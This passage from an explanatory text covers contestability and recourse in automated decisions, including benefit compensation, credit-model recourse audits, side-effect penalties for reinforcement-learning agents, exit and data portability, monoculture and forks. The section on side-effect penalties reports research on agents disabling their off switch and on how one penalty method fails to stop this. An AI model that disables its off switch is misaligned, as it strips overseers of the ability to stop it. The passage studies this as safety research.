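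Even the court's later starting point suits a car accident better than a software error. The victim of an accident usually knows what happened, while someone whose tax refund is missing may spend six months trying to learn why. It would be fairer for the period to start when the agency tells people about the fault, which would also stop an agency from benefiting by keeping quiet.

Agencies also have to reach people who may have moved, died or changed email address. Nearly a quarter of the 964 Australian job seekers had a recorded vulnerability such as homelessness, mental illness or poor literacy. If an invitation to apply reaches 60% of those affected, half of those it reaches apply, and the agency accepts 80% of the applications, only 24% of those affected will receive compensation. Paying lost benefit directly into a known bank account avoids most of this drop-off, although it misses people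 whose accounts have closed.

A lawful replacement for an automated system can require staff that the old system did not need. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) says that human decision-makers will consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before reducing or cancelling a payment. The Point (2026) reported that the government had announced A$44 million to repair the framework, largely for these decision-makers. DEWR does not expect to resume the remaining penalties until early 2027. The delay protects job seekers because DEWR has stopped these penalties and must build a lawful process before resuming them.

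### How far back to go

Cost and delay are good reasons to limit the reopening of old decisions, apart from the general value of finality. Suppose an agency underpaid 50,000 people by an average of A$60, and reviewing each file costs A$150. It would spend A$7.5 million to return A$3 million. If the same staff handle new claims, the review will also delay payments to people who need money now.

That is a reason not to recalculate every case, but the agency could still repay people. It could send everyone A$60, for A$3 million plus the expense of making the payments, and let those with larger losses ask for an individual assessment. Some people would get more than they lost. The Dutch government accepted the same inaccuracy on a much larger scale with its minimum payment, in order to pay people faster.

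Individual assessment can also be unfair between claimants, because it favours people who kept their payslips or can find a lawyer. DEWR argued that it was fair to compensate only some of the 964 job seekers, because the others might have lost their benefit under a lawful decision as well. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that the cancellation was still unlawful and immediately affected people's ability to afford basic necessities. His position seems stronger because DEWR's delay had made it harder to work out what a lawful decision would have been. Paying the other 313 people the same average amount would have cost about A$450,000, or 1% of the A$44 million for repairs.

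Reopening a decision can also reveal that a claimant received too much, as in the apportionment example. An agency could reasonably correct old errors only in the claimant's favour, since the agency made the mistake and she may have spent the money in good faith years ago. In late 2025 the Australian Parliament instead made income apportionment lawful retrospectively and created a scheme that pays people up to A$600. People don't have to search for old timesheets, but someone who repaid a much larger debt still gets no more than A$600.

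## Measuring which outcomes a person or system can still reach

A lender can refuse a loan without making a mistake, which leaves the applicant no grounds for appeal. She may still get the loan later if she earns more or pays off a debt. *Recourse* is a person's ability to get a different decision from a model by changing what they can about themselves. It differs from contesting a decision, where the person's circumstances stay the same and somebody else has to change the result.

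An auditor can test for recourse by listing a person's *reachable set*, meaning all the states they can still get to through actions open to them, and checking the model's decision in each. If the model would refuse them in every state, the prediction is *fixed*. Researchers have used the same idea to measure how much an action by a robot or software agent narrows what can happen afterwards.

### A refusal that no action can change

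Suppose a lender sorts applicants' incomes into bands from 0 to 3. The score is twice the income band, minus 5 if the applicant has ever defaulted on a loan, and the lender approves scores of 2 or more:

| | Band 0 | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No default | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Past default | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

An applicant in band 0 with no default can get a loan by moving up one band. An applicant with a default can score at most 1, so the lender will refuse him whatever he does.

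Let x be a person's current features and A(x) the set of actions they can take. The reachable set is R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}, and a refusal is fixed if the model refuses every state in R(x). For the applicant with a default in band 0, R(x) is the whole bottom row of the table.

Publishing the formula would show the applicant why he cannot get a loan but would not help him get one. The lender could give him recourse by counting only defaults from the last three years, or by deducting 4 points instead of 5, which would raise his highest possible score to 2. Either change could cost the lender money if old defaults predict new ones.

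The result also depends on which actions the auditor allows. If there were a band 4, the applicant could score 3 and would count as having recourse, even if he had no realistic chance of earning that much.

### Audits of credit models

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) turned this test into an optimisation problem for models that add up weighted features, like the one in the loan example. A solver finds the easiest permitted change that would lead to approval, or proves that none exists. They measured difficulty in percentiles, so raising an income from the 30th to the 50th percentile has a difficulty of 0.20. If someone has to change several features, only the largest shift counts.

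Ustun and colleagues tried the method on data about 30,000 credit card customers, assuming that people could change only their spending, payments and education. They trained nine versions of a model, each with a different amount of pressure to use fewer features. Accuracy hardly varied. The versions under little pressure gave everyone recourse, but more pressure left fewer people with recourse and raised its median difficulty from 0.20 to 0.39. The people without recourse lacked it because of a feature that recorded whether they had ever defaulted. Ustun and colleagues suggested replacing it with one for recent defaults.

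In another experiment, they trained one model on 112,500 people and a second on the same data without the 14,380 people under 35. Lenders' data often underrepresents young adults, who have had little time to build a credit history. Both models approved a tenth of applicants. The median difficulty for young adults was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second.

A route to approval may do the applicant little good. In a third dataset, one applicant had asked for $7,432 over 36 months. The solver's suggestions included borrowing $912 over 7 months and getting a telephone. Those changes would have changed the model's answer, but the applicant would not have got the loan they wanted, and a telephone would have done little to help them repay it. Ustun and colleagues warn that such advice can do harm when it improves someone's score without improving their ability to repay.

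*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) extended the test to any kind of model. Its program lists every reachable state, then runs the model on each to get its decision. The program accounts for links between features. For example, two more years of account history also make a person two years older. If the program runs out of time and has found only refusals, it reports the result as unknown.

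They trained three types of model on three public datasets. The table gives the share of refused applicants who had no recourse:

| Dataset | People | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On the FICO data, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally accurate, so a lender could reduce the share of fixed refusals by nine percentage points if it chose XGBoost. No type of model was best on all three datasets, which is a reason to audit each model. Researchers trained these models for the study, so the figures are not rates for real lenders.

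Tools that only offer advice can hide the problem. For the XGBoost model on the FICO data, an existing tool called DiCE suggested changes to 57.3% of refused applicants. The changes were impossible to make for 42.1% of all refused applicants, so about three-quarters of DiCE's advice was useless. DiCE also found no changes for another 21.1% who did have a route to approval.

Kothari and colleagues counted only limits that apply to everybody, such as being unable to get younger. Individuals face further limits. Someone who cares for a parent, for example, may be unable to work longer hours. Within the model's categories, a finding that a person has no recourse is therefore a proof, but if the analysis finds recourse, it may be too optimistic for that particular person.

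They also proved that a low rate of wrongful refusals can guarantee recourse. Suppose 1,000 people in a lender's records repaid their loans, and 50 of them had features that a refused applicant could reach. A model that would refuse her whatever changes she made would also wrongly refuse those 50 people, or 5% of those who repaid. So any model that wrongly refuses fewer than 5% of the people who repaid must leave her at least one route to approval.

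An accurate model can still leave some people without this protection. In an invented example from the same paper, the most accurate model refuses all 42 applicants who are at least 60 and have applied before. Fifteen of them would have repaid, but they cannot change their age or the fact that they have applied before. Lenders see repayment only from people they approve, so these 15 can never show that the model is wrong about them. The police patrols described earlier had a similar problem, because they recorded crime mainly where they had already looked.

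Fixed predictions are sometimes desirable. For example, spammers should not be able to get past a platform's spam filter by changing a few words. The same audit can look for changes like these that alter a prediction when they should not.

More recent work relaxes some limits of these audits. Checking existing applicants one at a time can miss people who apply later. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) tests groups of possible applicants at once, such as everyone with a past default at any income. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) samples reachable states instead of listing them all, so it can handle continuous features and actions with uncertain effects. If a model rejects 300 randomly chosen reachable states, an auditor can be about 95% confident that it would approve fewer than 1% of all reachable states. This does not prove that approval is out of reach, because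 the model might still approve a state that was not sampled.

### When the model changes after the advice

People need time to act on advice, and the lender may replace its model in the meantime. Suppose the lender tells the applicant in band 0 with no default that she needs to reach band 1. She takes a better-paid job with a long commute and reaches band 1 a year later, but by then the lender has retrained its model and requires a score of 3. Her score is 2, so the lender refuses her again.

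The lender could have told her to aim for band 2, where she would score 4 and pass under either rule. Researchers call this robust recourse. The applicant has to do more, and the extra effort is wasted if the model stays the same.

An algorithm called ROAR looks for the easiest action that would still work after the worst change to the model within a set limit. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) notes that this can make the advice much harder to follow, and proposes a method that assumes a narrower range of changes. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of ten features, each equal to 1. An applicant would need a margin of 1 point if every weight could fall by 0.1 at once, but only 0.1 points if the weights could fall by 0.1 in total. On real datasets, the new method sometimes made robust advice easier to follow by several orders of magnitude. The advice can still fail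 if the model changes more than assumed, and the applicant has no way to check that assumption.

*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) argues that developers should carry more of this burden. When a lender retrains its model, it can often choose among several that are about equally accurate, and could pick one that keeps its earlier advice valid. Where such a model exists, this seems fairer because the lender controls the update and the applicant does not. But if people in band 1 have begun to default more often, the lender may have no accurate model under which they qualify. Honouring the old advice would then mean lending to people who are likely to get into financial trouble.

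### What an agent's action puts out of reach

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a numerical reward. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly loses no reward by breaking a vase in its path. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking each fragile object, but they would probably forget some. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed a general penalty for making states unreachable.

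Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. In the simplest version, it is the highest probability of ever getting there. Another version also gives less credit to states that take longer to reach. If s is the current state, s′ is a baseline for comparison and S is the set of all states, relative reachability is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where the sum runs over every state y in S. This is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. At each step, the agent's reward is its task reward minus β × d, where β sets how much the loss matters.

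Suppose a robot starts at the bottom left of a grid with two rows and three columns. It has to get to the bottom right, and a vase stands in the square between. The vase can be intact with the robot in any of the other five squares, or broken with the robot in any of the six, which makes 11 states. At the start the robot can reach all of them. After breaking the vase it can reach only six, so d is 5/11. Going around the vase keeps all 11 reachable. The direct route takes two moves and the detour takes four, so if each move carries a penalty of 1 and the damage penalty βd is applied once, the detour has the lower total penalty when β is above 4.4.

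Under relative reachability, the penalty grows when an agent that has already broken one vase breaks another. Two vases, each either intact or broken, have four combined conditions if the robot's position is ignored. Breaking one vase puts two of the four out of reach, and breaking both puts out three, so the loss rises from 1/2 to 3/4. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, would reach its maximum with the first vase and give the agent no reason to spare the second.

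Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals alongside its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total future reward the agent could earn for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

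R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the same grid, suppose one auxiliary goal earns 1 point for every step that the vase is intact, and the other earns 1 point for every step that it is broken. Each step of delay reduces a point's value by 10%. These are the values at the robot's first move:

| First move | "Intact" goal | "Broken" goal | Total change from waiting | Share of the waiting total |
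|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 1 | 9 | 9.9 | 0.55 |
| Go up | 10 | 7.29 | 0.81 | 0.04 |

Breaking the vase has by far the largest penalty, even though neither auxiliary goal is the robot's task and the two conflict. Turner and colleagues found that randomly generated goals also worked and that as few as five were enough in their small grids. They argue that damage tends to affect many goals at once, including the one the designers should have specified.

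### Choosing a baseline

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but the agent is then also penalized for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with either penalty took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

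Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This prevents the interference but can lead the agent to undo its own work. In one test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt that would have broken it. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, so that it broke as it would have in the baseline.

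The *stepwise inaction* method, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, avoided both failures. The comparison has to look ahead, though, because a vase that the agent places on a belt may not break until two steps later. The method also works badly where doing nothing is dangerous. If a self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, it gets no added penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee, because the spill is compared with a crash.

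Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for gaining options as well as for losing them, partly to discourage it from disabling its off switch. An agent that disables the switch keeps options it would lose if it were shut down, so a penalty on losses alone gives it no reason to leave the switch working. In Turner and colleagues' five test grids, only their full method passed every test. The relative reachability agent failed the off-switch and rescued-vase tests, though Turner and colleagues expected it to pass both if it used their baseline and also penalised gains.

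Even attainable utility preservation failed the off-switch test when it looked only one step ahead. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now seems to change very little. At the usual settings, the penalty before scaling was 1 instead of 250. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

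The strength of the penalty, λ, also affects whether an agent finishes its task. In Turner and colleagues' grids, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal, because finishing ended its access to every auxiliary goal. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent operates to keep the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes within a limit, but somebody still has to define which outcomes are undesirable.

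The evidence for the two original penalties comes from very small simulated worlds. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impossible for an agent with access to an office's files and email. Deployed agents therefore also need tools for undoing their actions.

### Whose options count

Both penalties measure what the agent itself can still do. This is adequate for a broken vase, which the agent loses along with everyone else, but it misses the harm to the tenant who lost her flat. The matching software could do everything after her eviction that it could do before, so a penalty on its own lost options would have been zero.

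Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, added other people's prospects to the agent's reward. When the agent finishes and leaves the world in state s′, it receives

α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′).

The agent's own reward for the last step is r, γ discounts the future, and V(s′) is how well someone else could do from s′. The agent may lack information about who comes next or what they want, so it averages over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability P(V). The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and other people's outcomes count.

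They also tested a version in which two agents act at the same time and the first adds a share of the second's reward to its own. Each agent has to make a box in a factory, and there is only one key. An agent that leaves with the key loses nothing itself, but the other can never finish. The agents lost points for each step, and the second lost 100 more if it never got the key:

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Total |
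|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| From 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so a weight of just over 1/90 is enough to change the first agent's behaviour. If the weight is above 1, the first agent lets the second agent use the key first.

Adding up people's prospects allows an agent to harm one person if others gain enough. In another example, agents want to play with a doll, and the acting agent decides where to leave it. Using the formula above, the agent moves the doll closer to most of the others, which makes things worse for one of them. If the formula gives no credit for improving anyone's prospects, the agent leaves the doll where it is to avoid that harm. A benefit agency faces the same choice when a faster system helps most claimants but cuts off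 a few.

Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have no realistic way to find out what other people value, and that people's gains and losses may not share a common scale. Whoever sets the weights can ignore someone entirely by setting that person's weight to zero.

### Counting options and valuing them

A more basic objection is that the number of reachable states doesn't measure how good those states are. The applicant with a past default can reach four states, and none gets him a loan. Dividing incomes into eight bands instead of four would double the number of states without helping him.

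The count also depends on how the designer describes the world. If the designer of the vase grid also recorded which of four ways the intact vase was facing, and the robot could turn it, there would be 20 intact states and 6 broken ones. Breaking the vase would then put 77% of states out of reach instead of 45%, even though the damage would be the same.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, which people could supply through feedback. Suppose the tenant could live in her flat, her sister's spare room, a hostel or on a friend's floor. With equal weights, losing the flat counts as 0.25, while losing both the hostel and the friend's floor counts as 0.5. If she gives the flat a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, losing the flat counts as 0.7 and losing the other two as 0.2. The second set measures her losses much better, but only because she chose the weights. If an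 agency chose them for her, it could rate a hostel nearly as highly as the flat.

Turner and colleagues defend unweighted options by arguing that designers often do not know the right goal, so they should keep many goals within reach until they can correct the agent. This argument is good for a robot whose instructions may be wrong, but weaker for the tenant, who already knows which outcome she wants.

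An alternative is to name the states that must never occur. Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, calls a system responsible only if no sequence of its permitted actions can lead to a forbidden state. A benefit agency could guarantee suspensive effect with software that cannot stop a payment while an appeal is undecided. The agency would not have to rank every possible outcome, but the software would prevent only the harms that somebody had thought to list. It would also restrict only the agency's actions, so a landlord could still evict a tenant for a reason unrelated to the payment.

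## Leaving a system or running an alternative beside it

A claimant can appeal and a borrower can raise her income, but an official or a lender still decides whether that is enough. The claimant or borrower may be able to change course without the decision-maker's consent by leaving the system or by moving to a fork, a separate version of the system that somebody else controls.

The economist Albert Hirschman contrasted exit with *voice*, which means staying and complaining in the hope of improvement. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay on his 1970 book of the same name, Hirschman (1980) argued that voice gives an organisation much more information than exit does. A lender that loses a customer may learn only that she has gone, while it can learn from a complaint which figure was wrong. An organisation may not even notice exit if unhappy customers move between equally bad providers, because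 each gains customers as fast as it loses them.

Easy exit can also weaken the pressure for reform, since the first to leave are often the people who would have complained most effectively. Supporters of Britain's National Health Service used this argument against giving private patients access to the service's cheaper medicines and laboratory tests. They wanted educated, vocal middle-class patients to stay in the service as critics. Keeping them there means that some people put up with poor care for the sake of others who cannot leave, and it helps only if the service acts on complaints.

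The historical evidence is mixed on whether people leaving a state push it to reform. *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) cites a study of Italy before the First World War that found the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. In Ireland, by contrast, heavy emigration in the 1950s alarmed the political parties so much that they accepted a national development plan in 1958. East Germany faced a similar outflow and built the Berlin Wall.

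Leaving a system pushes an organisation to improve it mainly when the organisation needs the people who leave. A company loses revenue when a customer leaves, but a benefit agency saves money when an eligible claimant does, so her exit gives the agency little reason to improve.

### When leaving costs more than staying

A person gains by changing providers only if the added benefit exceeds the switching cost, C. If a rival is worth b more per month to her and she expects to use it for T months, she will stay as long as bT is less than C. C tends to grow as she builds up a history and connections that she cannot take with her.

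Suppose a cleaner finds work through an online platform, and a rival platform would pay her £60 a month more. She expects to keep working for another two years, so moving would bring her £1,440. On the new platform she would earn less until she had replaced her reviews, and some of her regular clients would not follow her:

| | After 3 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and checks | £200 | £200 |
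| Reviews to replace, at £5 each | £100 (20 reviews) | £800 (160 reviews) |
| Regular clients lost, at £40 each | £80 (2 clients) | £600 (15 clients) |
| Total cost of moving | £380 | £1,600 |

She would gain by accepting the rival's offer after three months but not after two years, because by then she would lose more income while earning new reviews. The platform can take advantage of this by paying her less than its rival would. The difference can reach nearly £16 a month after three months, and nearly £67 after two years, before she gains by leaving.

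If all her clients came with her, the cost would fall to £1,000 and the move would be worthwhile. But each client may use other workers on the platform and would have switching costs too. A group can therefore stay where it is even though every member would be better off if they all moved together. Increasing returns kept railways on one gauge in a similar way.

### Measuring the barrier in a recommender system

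Someone may also want to keep using a service but stop it from relying on her old tastes. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, proposed a measure called *barrier-to-exit*, which is meant to approximate how much effort a user must make before a recommender system registers a change in her preferences.

The inputs are a user's ratings, their dates, and a score for how closely each item fits a category. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, sets out the calculation. For each period, it multiplies each rating by the item's relevance to the category and adds up the results:

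c = Σ (relevance × rating).

If a reader gives five stars to a thriller with a relevance of 1 and four stars to a crime novel with a relevance of 0.5, her revealed preference for thrillers is 5 × 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 7. The upper and lower thresholds are two standard deviations above and below the average of her recent values. When her preference falls from above the upper threshold to below the lower one, the barrier is the sum of the values in between.

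Suppose her thresholds stay at 8 and 2, although in practice they would move. If her monthly values are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, the barrier is 7 + 5 + 3, or 15. If they are 9, 5 and 1, the barrier is 5.

The inputs don't include what the system recommended, so a reader who slowly tires of thrillers can have the same barrier as one the system keeps steering back to thrillers. The measure can also be calculated only for people whose ratings crossed both thresholds, which leaves out anyone who never managed to change course.

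Rakova and Chowdhury demonstrated the measure on data from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site. Rystrøm describes this as a proof of concept, and it does not show how hard such systems are to redirect in general. Rystrøm then applied the measure to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. After adjusting for the number of ratings people made, he found that the barrier rose by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the period.

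This is weak evidence that Amazon made it harder for readers to change, and Rystrøm himself says he found no "smoking gun". The data held ratings from about 15 million users, but only about 50,000 of them had enough ratings and a large enough change in preference to be included. There were few observations from the early years. Amazon also learns from what people browse and buy, which the ratings do not show.

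### What moves with a person's data

If the cleaner could take her reviews with her, moving after two years would cost £800 instead of £1,600. Article 20 of the GDPR gives people a right to data portability, but it would probably not help her much. It entitles her to receive the personal data she has provided to a company, in a machine-readable format, and to pass it to another company. Where technically feasible, the first company must send the data directly.

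Under guidelines from European data protection regulators, "provided" data includes what a person types into a form and what a company observes, such as their search history or journeys. It excludes what the company infers, such as a credit score. The cleaner could take her profile and job history, but probably not her reviews, because her clients wrote them. Even if she had a list of her clients, they would not automatically follow her.

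People sometimes benefit from leaving a system's inferences about them behind. A borrower could take her payment history to a second lender, which might judge it more favourably than the first did. But portability does not delete the original data, so the first lender can keep its score and may share it if the law allows.

The right applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract. It excludes processing necessary for a public task, so the tenant could not normally use it to move her housing benefit records. She could ask for a copy under the separate right of access, but no other agency would have to act on the copy.

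The EU's Data Act goes further for customers of cloud services. Since September 2025, providers have had to let customers start switching on no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the transfer, or up to seven months if it shows that 30 days is not technically feasible. After the transfer period, the customer must have at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. Until 12 January 2027, the provider can charge no more than its own costs for the switch. After that it can't charge for switching at all, though it can still impose a penalty for ending a contract early.

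Providers of basic computing infrastructure must also take reasonable steps to help the customer get equivalent functions elsewhere. Providers of more complete software mainly have to offer open interfaces and a usable export of the data. The customer still has to make its own programs work with the new service.

### When every alternative gives the same answer

Leaving a system also does not help if the next provider relies on the same model or data. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) describe the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one employer after another. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to mark him down because of a mental health condition.

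Researchers call this *algorithmic monoculture*. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) says it arises partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems, and warns that a shared system can lock people out of many opportunities at once. Different models can also share a fault in their data, much as one company after another held inaccurate reports about Catherine Taylor.

Suppose three lenders each refuse 30% of applicants. If they use the same model and rule, 30% of applicants cannot borrow from any of them. If their decisions were independent, only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, would be refused by all three. Real lenders fall somewhere in between, because they all look for signs that a person will not repay. Independent decisions would let more people borrow, but some of the additional loans would not be repaid.

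*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested whether models with shared components concentrate bad outcomes on the same people, and found mixed results. When developers adapted a common base model for different tasks, the adaptation method significantly affected how similar the outcomes were. A shared supplier is therefore a reason to check whether the same people get refused, but it does not prove that they do.

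Monoculture can harm employers too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate for any one member deciding alone. With separate algorithms, one firm may notice a good candidate whom another overlooked.

In a later paper, Raghavan and Hedden argue that critics have overstated the danger of exclusion. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C. If both firms rank them in that order, the first hires A and the second hires B, so B gets a job even though the first firm rejected B. If the firms ranked the candidates differently, one candidate would still end up without a job, because the number of jobs limits how many people can be hired, whatever algorithms the firms use.

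But when firms rank candidates differently, the order in which they hire can change who misses out. Suppose the first firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and the second ranks them A, C, B. B is left without a job if the first firm hires first, and C is if the second firm does. If both firms used the first firm's ranking, changing the hiring order later would not help C, who would miss out either way.

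The argument from a fixed number of places also suits jobs better than loans. Lenders can often make more loans if they find more applicants acceptable, so a second opinion may increase the number of loans. Hedden and Raghavan credit monoculture with a real advantage, since discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm produces all the results. In Hirschman's terms, a shared system makes exit less useful but can make a successful complaint more valuable. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest combining several algorithms into one, which could match or improve on the results of using them separately, though they doubt whether this is practical.

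### Copying a system and changing its rules

When no existing alternative is better, people can sometimes make one by copying the system. Open-source licences allow anybody to copy a program's code, change it and publish the result. In 2010 developers unhappy with Oracle's control of the office suite OpenOffice.org copied it and continued their work as LibreOffice. Oracle owned the old name, so the developers needed a new one and had to persuade volunteers and users to follow them. Both programs could open the same files, so each user could switch without waiting for colleagues. A credible threat to copy the code and leave can also make a project's managers listen to complaints.

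A fork is harder when people have to agree about who owns something. Ethereum is a large network of computers that maintains a shared ledger for a digital currency called ether and runs programs that hold and transfer ether automatically. In 2016 one of these programs, an investment fund called The DAO, raised ether worth about $150 million. That June an attacker took about 3.6 million ether by exploiting a flaw that let them request withdrawals repeatedly before the program updated the balance.

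The DAO's rules kept the attacker from spending the money for several weeks, while Ethereum's users argued about what to do. On 20 July most of the network switched to software that moved the DAO's ether, including the stolen part, into a program that would refund investors. A minority refused the change and kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

Both ledgers contained every transaction up to the split, including those since the theft. Someone with 10 ether before the split had 10 on each ledger afterwards. The developers had to choose which accounts to change, and every exchange and business had to choose which ledger to support. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, about 87% favoured the refund, but the voters held only a small fraction of all ether. A company that had issued a token in exchange for a gold bar would still owe only one bar, although the token now existed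 on both ledgers, so it would have to choose which ledger's token to honour.

On the main ledger, the attacker lost the stolen ether and investors could recover their money. The refund came from the DAO's own funds, so other holders did not pay for it. On Ethereum Classic, the attacker kept the coins and the investors bore the loss, although each coin there was worth much less. People who had sold ether at a low price after the theft got nothing back on either ledger. Some exchanges also paid out Classic coins by accident, because a transaction meant for one ledger could work on the other. Opponents of the refund also objected that a ledger is less trustworthy if a majority can change who owns what.

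The fork could return the money because the disputed property existed on the ledger. Software agents can similarly branch their work on files, but a benefit claim has effects that nobody can copy. If a charity copied the agency's software and corrected the tenant's record, it could show how much she should receive, but it would need its own money to pay her rent.

### When a public agency depends on a vendor

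The agency itself may be unable to leave its software supplier. In 1997 the Microsoft manager Aaron Contorer wrote in a memo to Bill Gates that switching costs had given customers the patience to stay with Windows "through all our mistakes". He thought customers hoped Microsoft would improve Windows so they would not have to switch. The European Commission quoted the memo in its 2004 decision against the company.

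According to *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a public service that leaves a cloud provider may need to rewrite applications, move large datasets, replace the systems that identify users and monitor performance, rebuild adapted AI models, and retrain staff. A government can have full legal authority over a service and still be unable to change providers without interrupting it.

Suppose a benefit agency could save €500,000 a year by changing vendor:

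| Part of the move | One-off cost |
|---|---|
| Rewriting applications | €1,500,000 |
| Running both systems during the change | €700,000 |
| Retraining staff | €400,000 |
| Replacing identity and monitoring systems | €300,000 |
| Charges for transferring data | €100,000 |
| Total | €3,000,000 |

The agency would take six years to recover the cost of moving. If the Data Act removed the transfer charges, it would still take 5.8 years, so a manager with a five-year budget would stay. But if the new system also prevented €300,000 a year in losses to claimants, the total benefit would be €800,000 a year, and the move would repay its cost in less than four years. The agency's accounts would not show this unless somebody measured what its errors cost claimants.

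Running both systems for a while (a fork) lets staff compare the systems' decisions on the same cases before the old one closes. The agency has to decide in advance which system's result counts, so that a claimant does not get two conflicting decisions.

Tran identifies two conditions for changing course. Evidence of a fault has to reach a body with the authority to require a correction, and an alternative has to remain technically, contractually and organisationally feasible. He calls the second *retained option value*. An agency that owns its data but cannot test the software without the vendor's help may never get the evidence. Another may get the evidence but be unable to act on it because it has lost the staff who understood the old rules.

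The theory draws on 72 sources that Tran chose for their relevance, and he acknowledges that nobody can fully reconstruct the selection. He also examines national statistics on computing power and investment, but these mostly don't measure how feasible exit is. A better test would be to ask an agency to move a small service to another supplier and record how long it takes.

### Whether a person can leave the state

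People once limited political authority directly by leaving. Hirschman describes the Nambikuara of central Brazil, whose families could leave a band with a demanding or incompetent chief and join another. He argues that a modern state could not survive if its citizens could leave with almost no difficulty or loss whenever they were dissatisfied.

In practice, people with money can leave most easily. Eighteenth-century writers such as Montesquieu hoped that rulers would govern better if merchants could move their wealth abroad. Hirschman notes that wealthy people now also threaten to do this to resist taxes and social reforms. Those who stay behind may then have a worse public service and fewer influential allies.

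A person has a real exit from a state decision only if she can reach another authority that will meet her need and the decision does not follow her there. The tenant has no other authority to turn to if the agency is the only source of housing benefit where she lives. She could move, but she would need a deposit for a flat, and the agency in the new area might use the same payroll match. Choosing among providers within a programme does not give a person this exit either. An Illinois Medicaid recipient who changes her care plan within the ninety days still depends on the state for her eligibility.

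Leaving a system may protect a person from its future decisions, but it rarely frees her from those already made. People who leave are more likely to keep their debts than their benefits. Giving up unemployment benefit would not have cancelled a Robodebt demand, and a 2016 Australian law lets officials stop some people with welfare debts from leaving the country.

People who cannot leave a system have to rely on voice, meaning they try to change it from within. Hirschman observed that party activists with no other party to join often fight hardest to change their own, and cited their success in winning the US presidential nominations for Barry Goldwater in 1964 and George McGovern in 1972. A claimant who has lost her income has just as few alternatives, but less time and money to press her case. If staff could handle her claim outside the software, or a tribunal that the agency does not control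 could hear it, she could have some of the protection a customer gets from being able to leave, without having to leave the state.

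## Undoing the actions of software agents

Copying and branching are easier for software agents than for benefit claims, because much of what an agent changes is data that its operator controls. A programmer can save every file before a coding agent edits it. But once an agent emails a client or books a hotel room, someone else controls part of what changed.

Database engineers faced this problem long before language models. A database normally groups related changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. This can mean locking the records until the transaction ends, which is impractical for a job that lasts hours or involves several companies. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*, which splits a long job into short steps that each take effect immediately. The programmer pairs each step with a compensating step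 meant to undo it. If the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating steps for the completed steps in reverse order.

### A trip that falls through

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, use a travel booking to show where this approach falls short. Here is a version with invented prices, in which an agent arranges a visit to a client:

| Step | Compensating step | What remains |
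|---|---|---|
| 1. Book a refundable flight for £300 | Cancel for a full refund | Nothing |
| 2. Book a hotel room for £200 | Cancel for a fee | A £40 loss |
| 3. Email the client to confirm the visit | Send a correction | The client has read the first email and may have acted on it |

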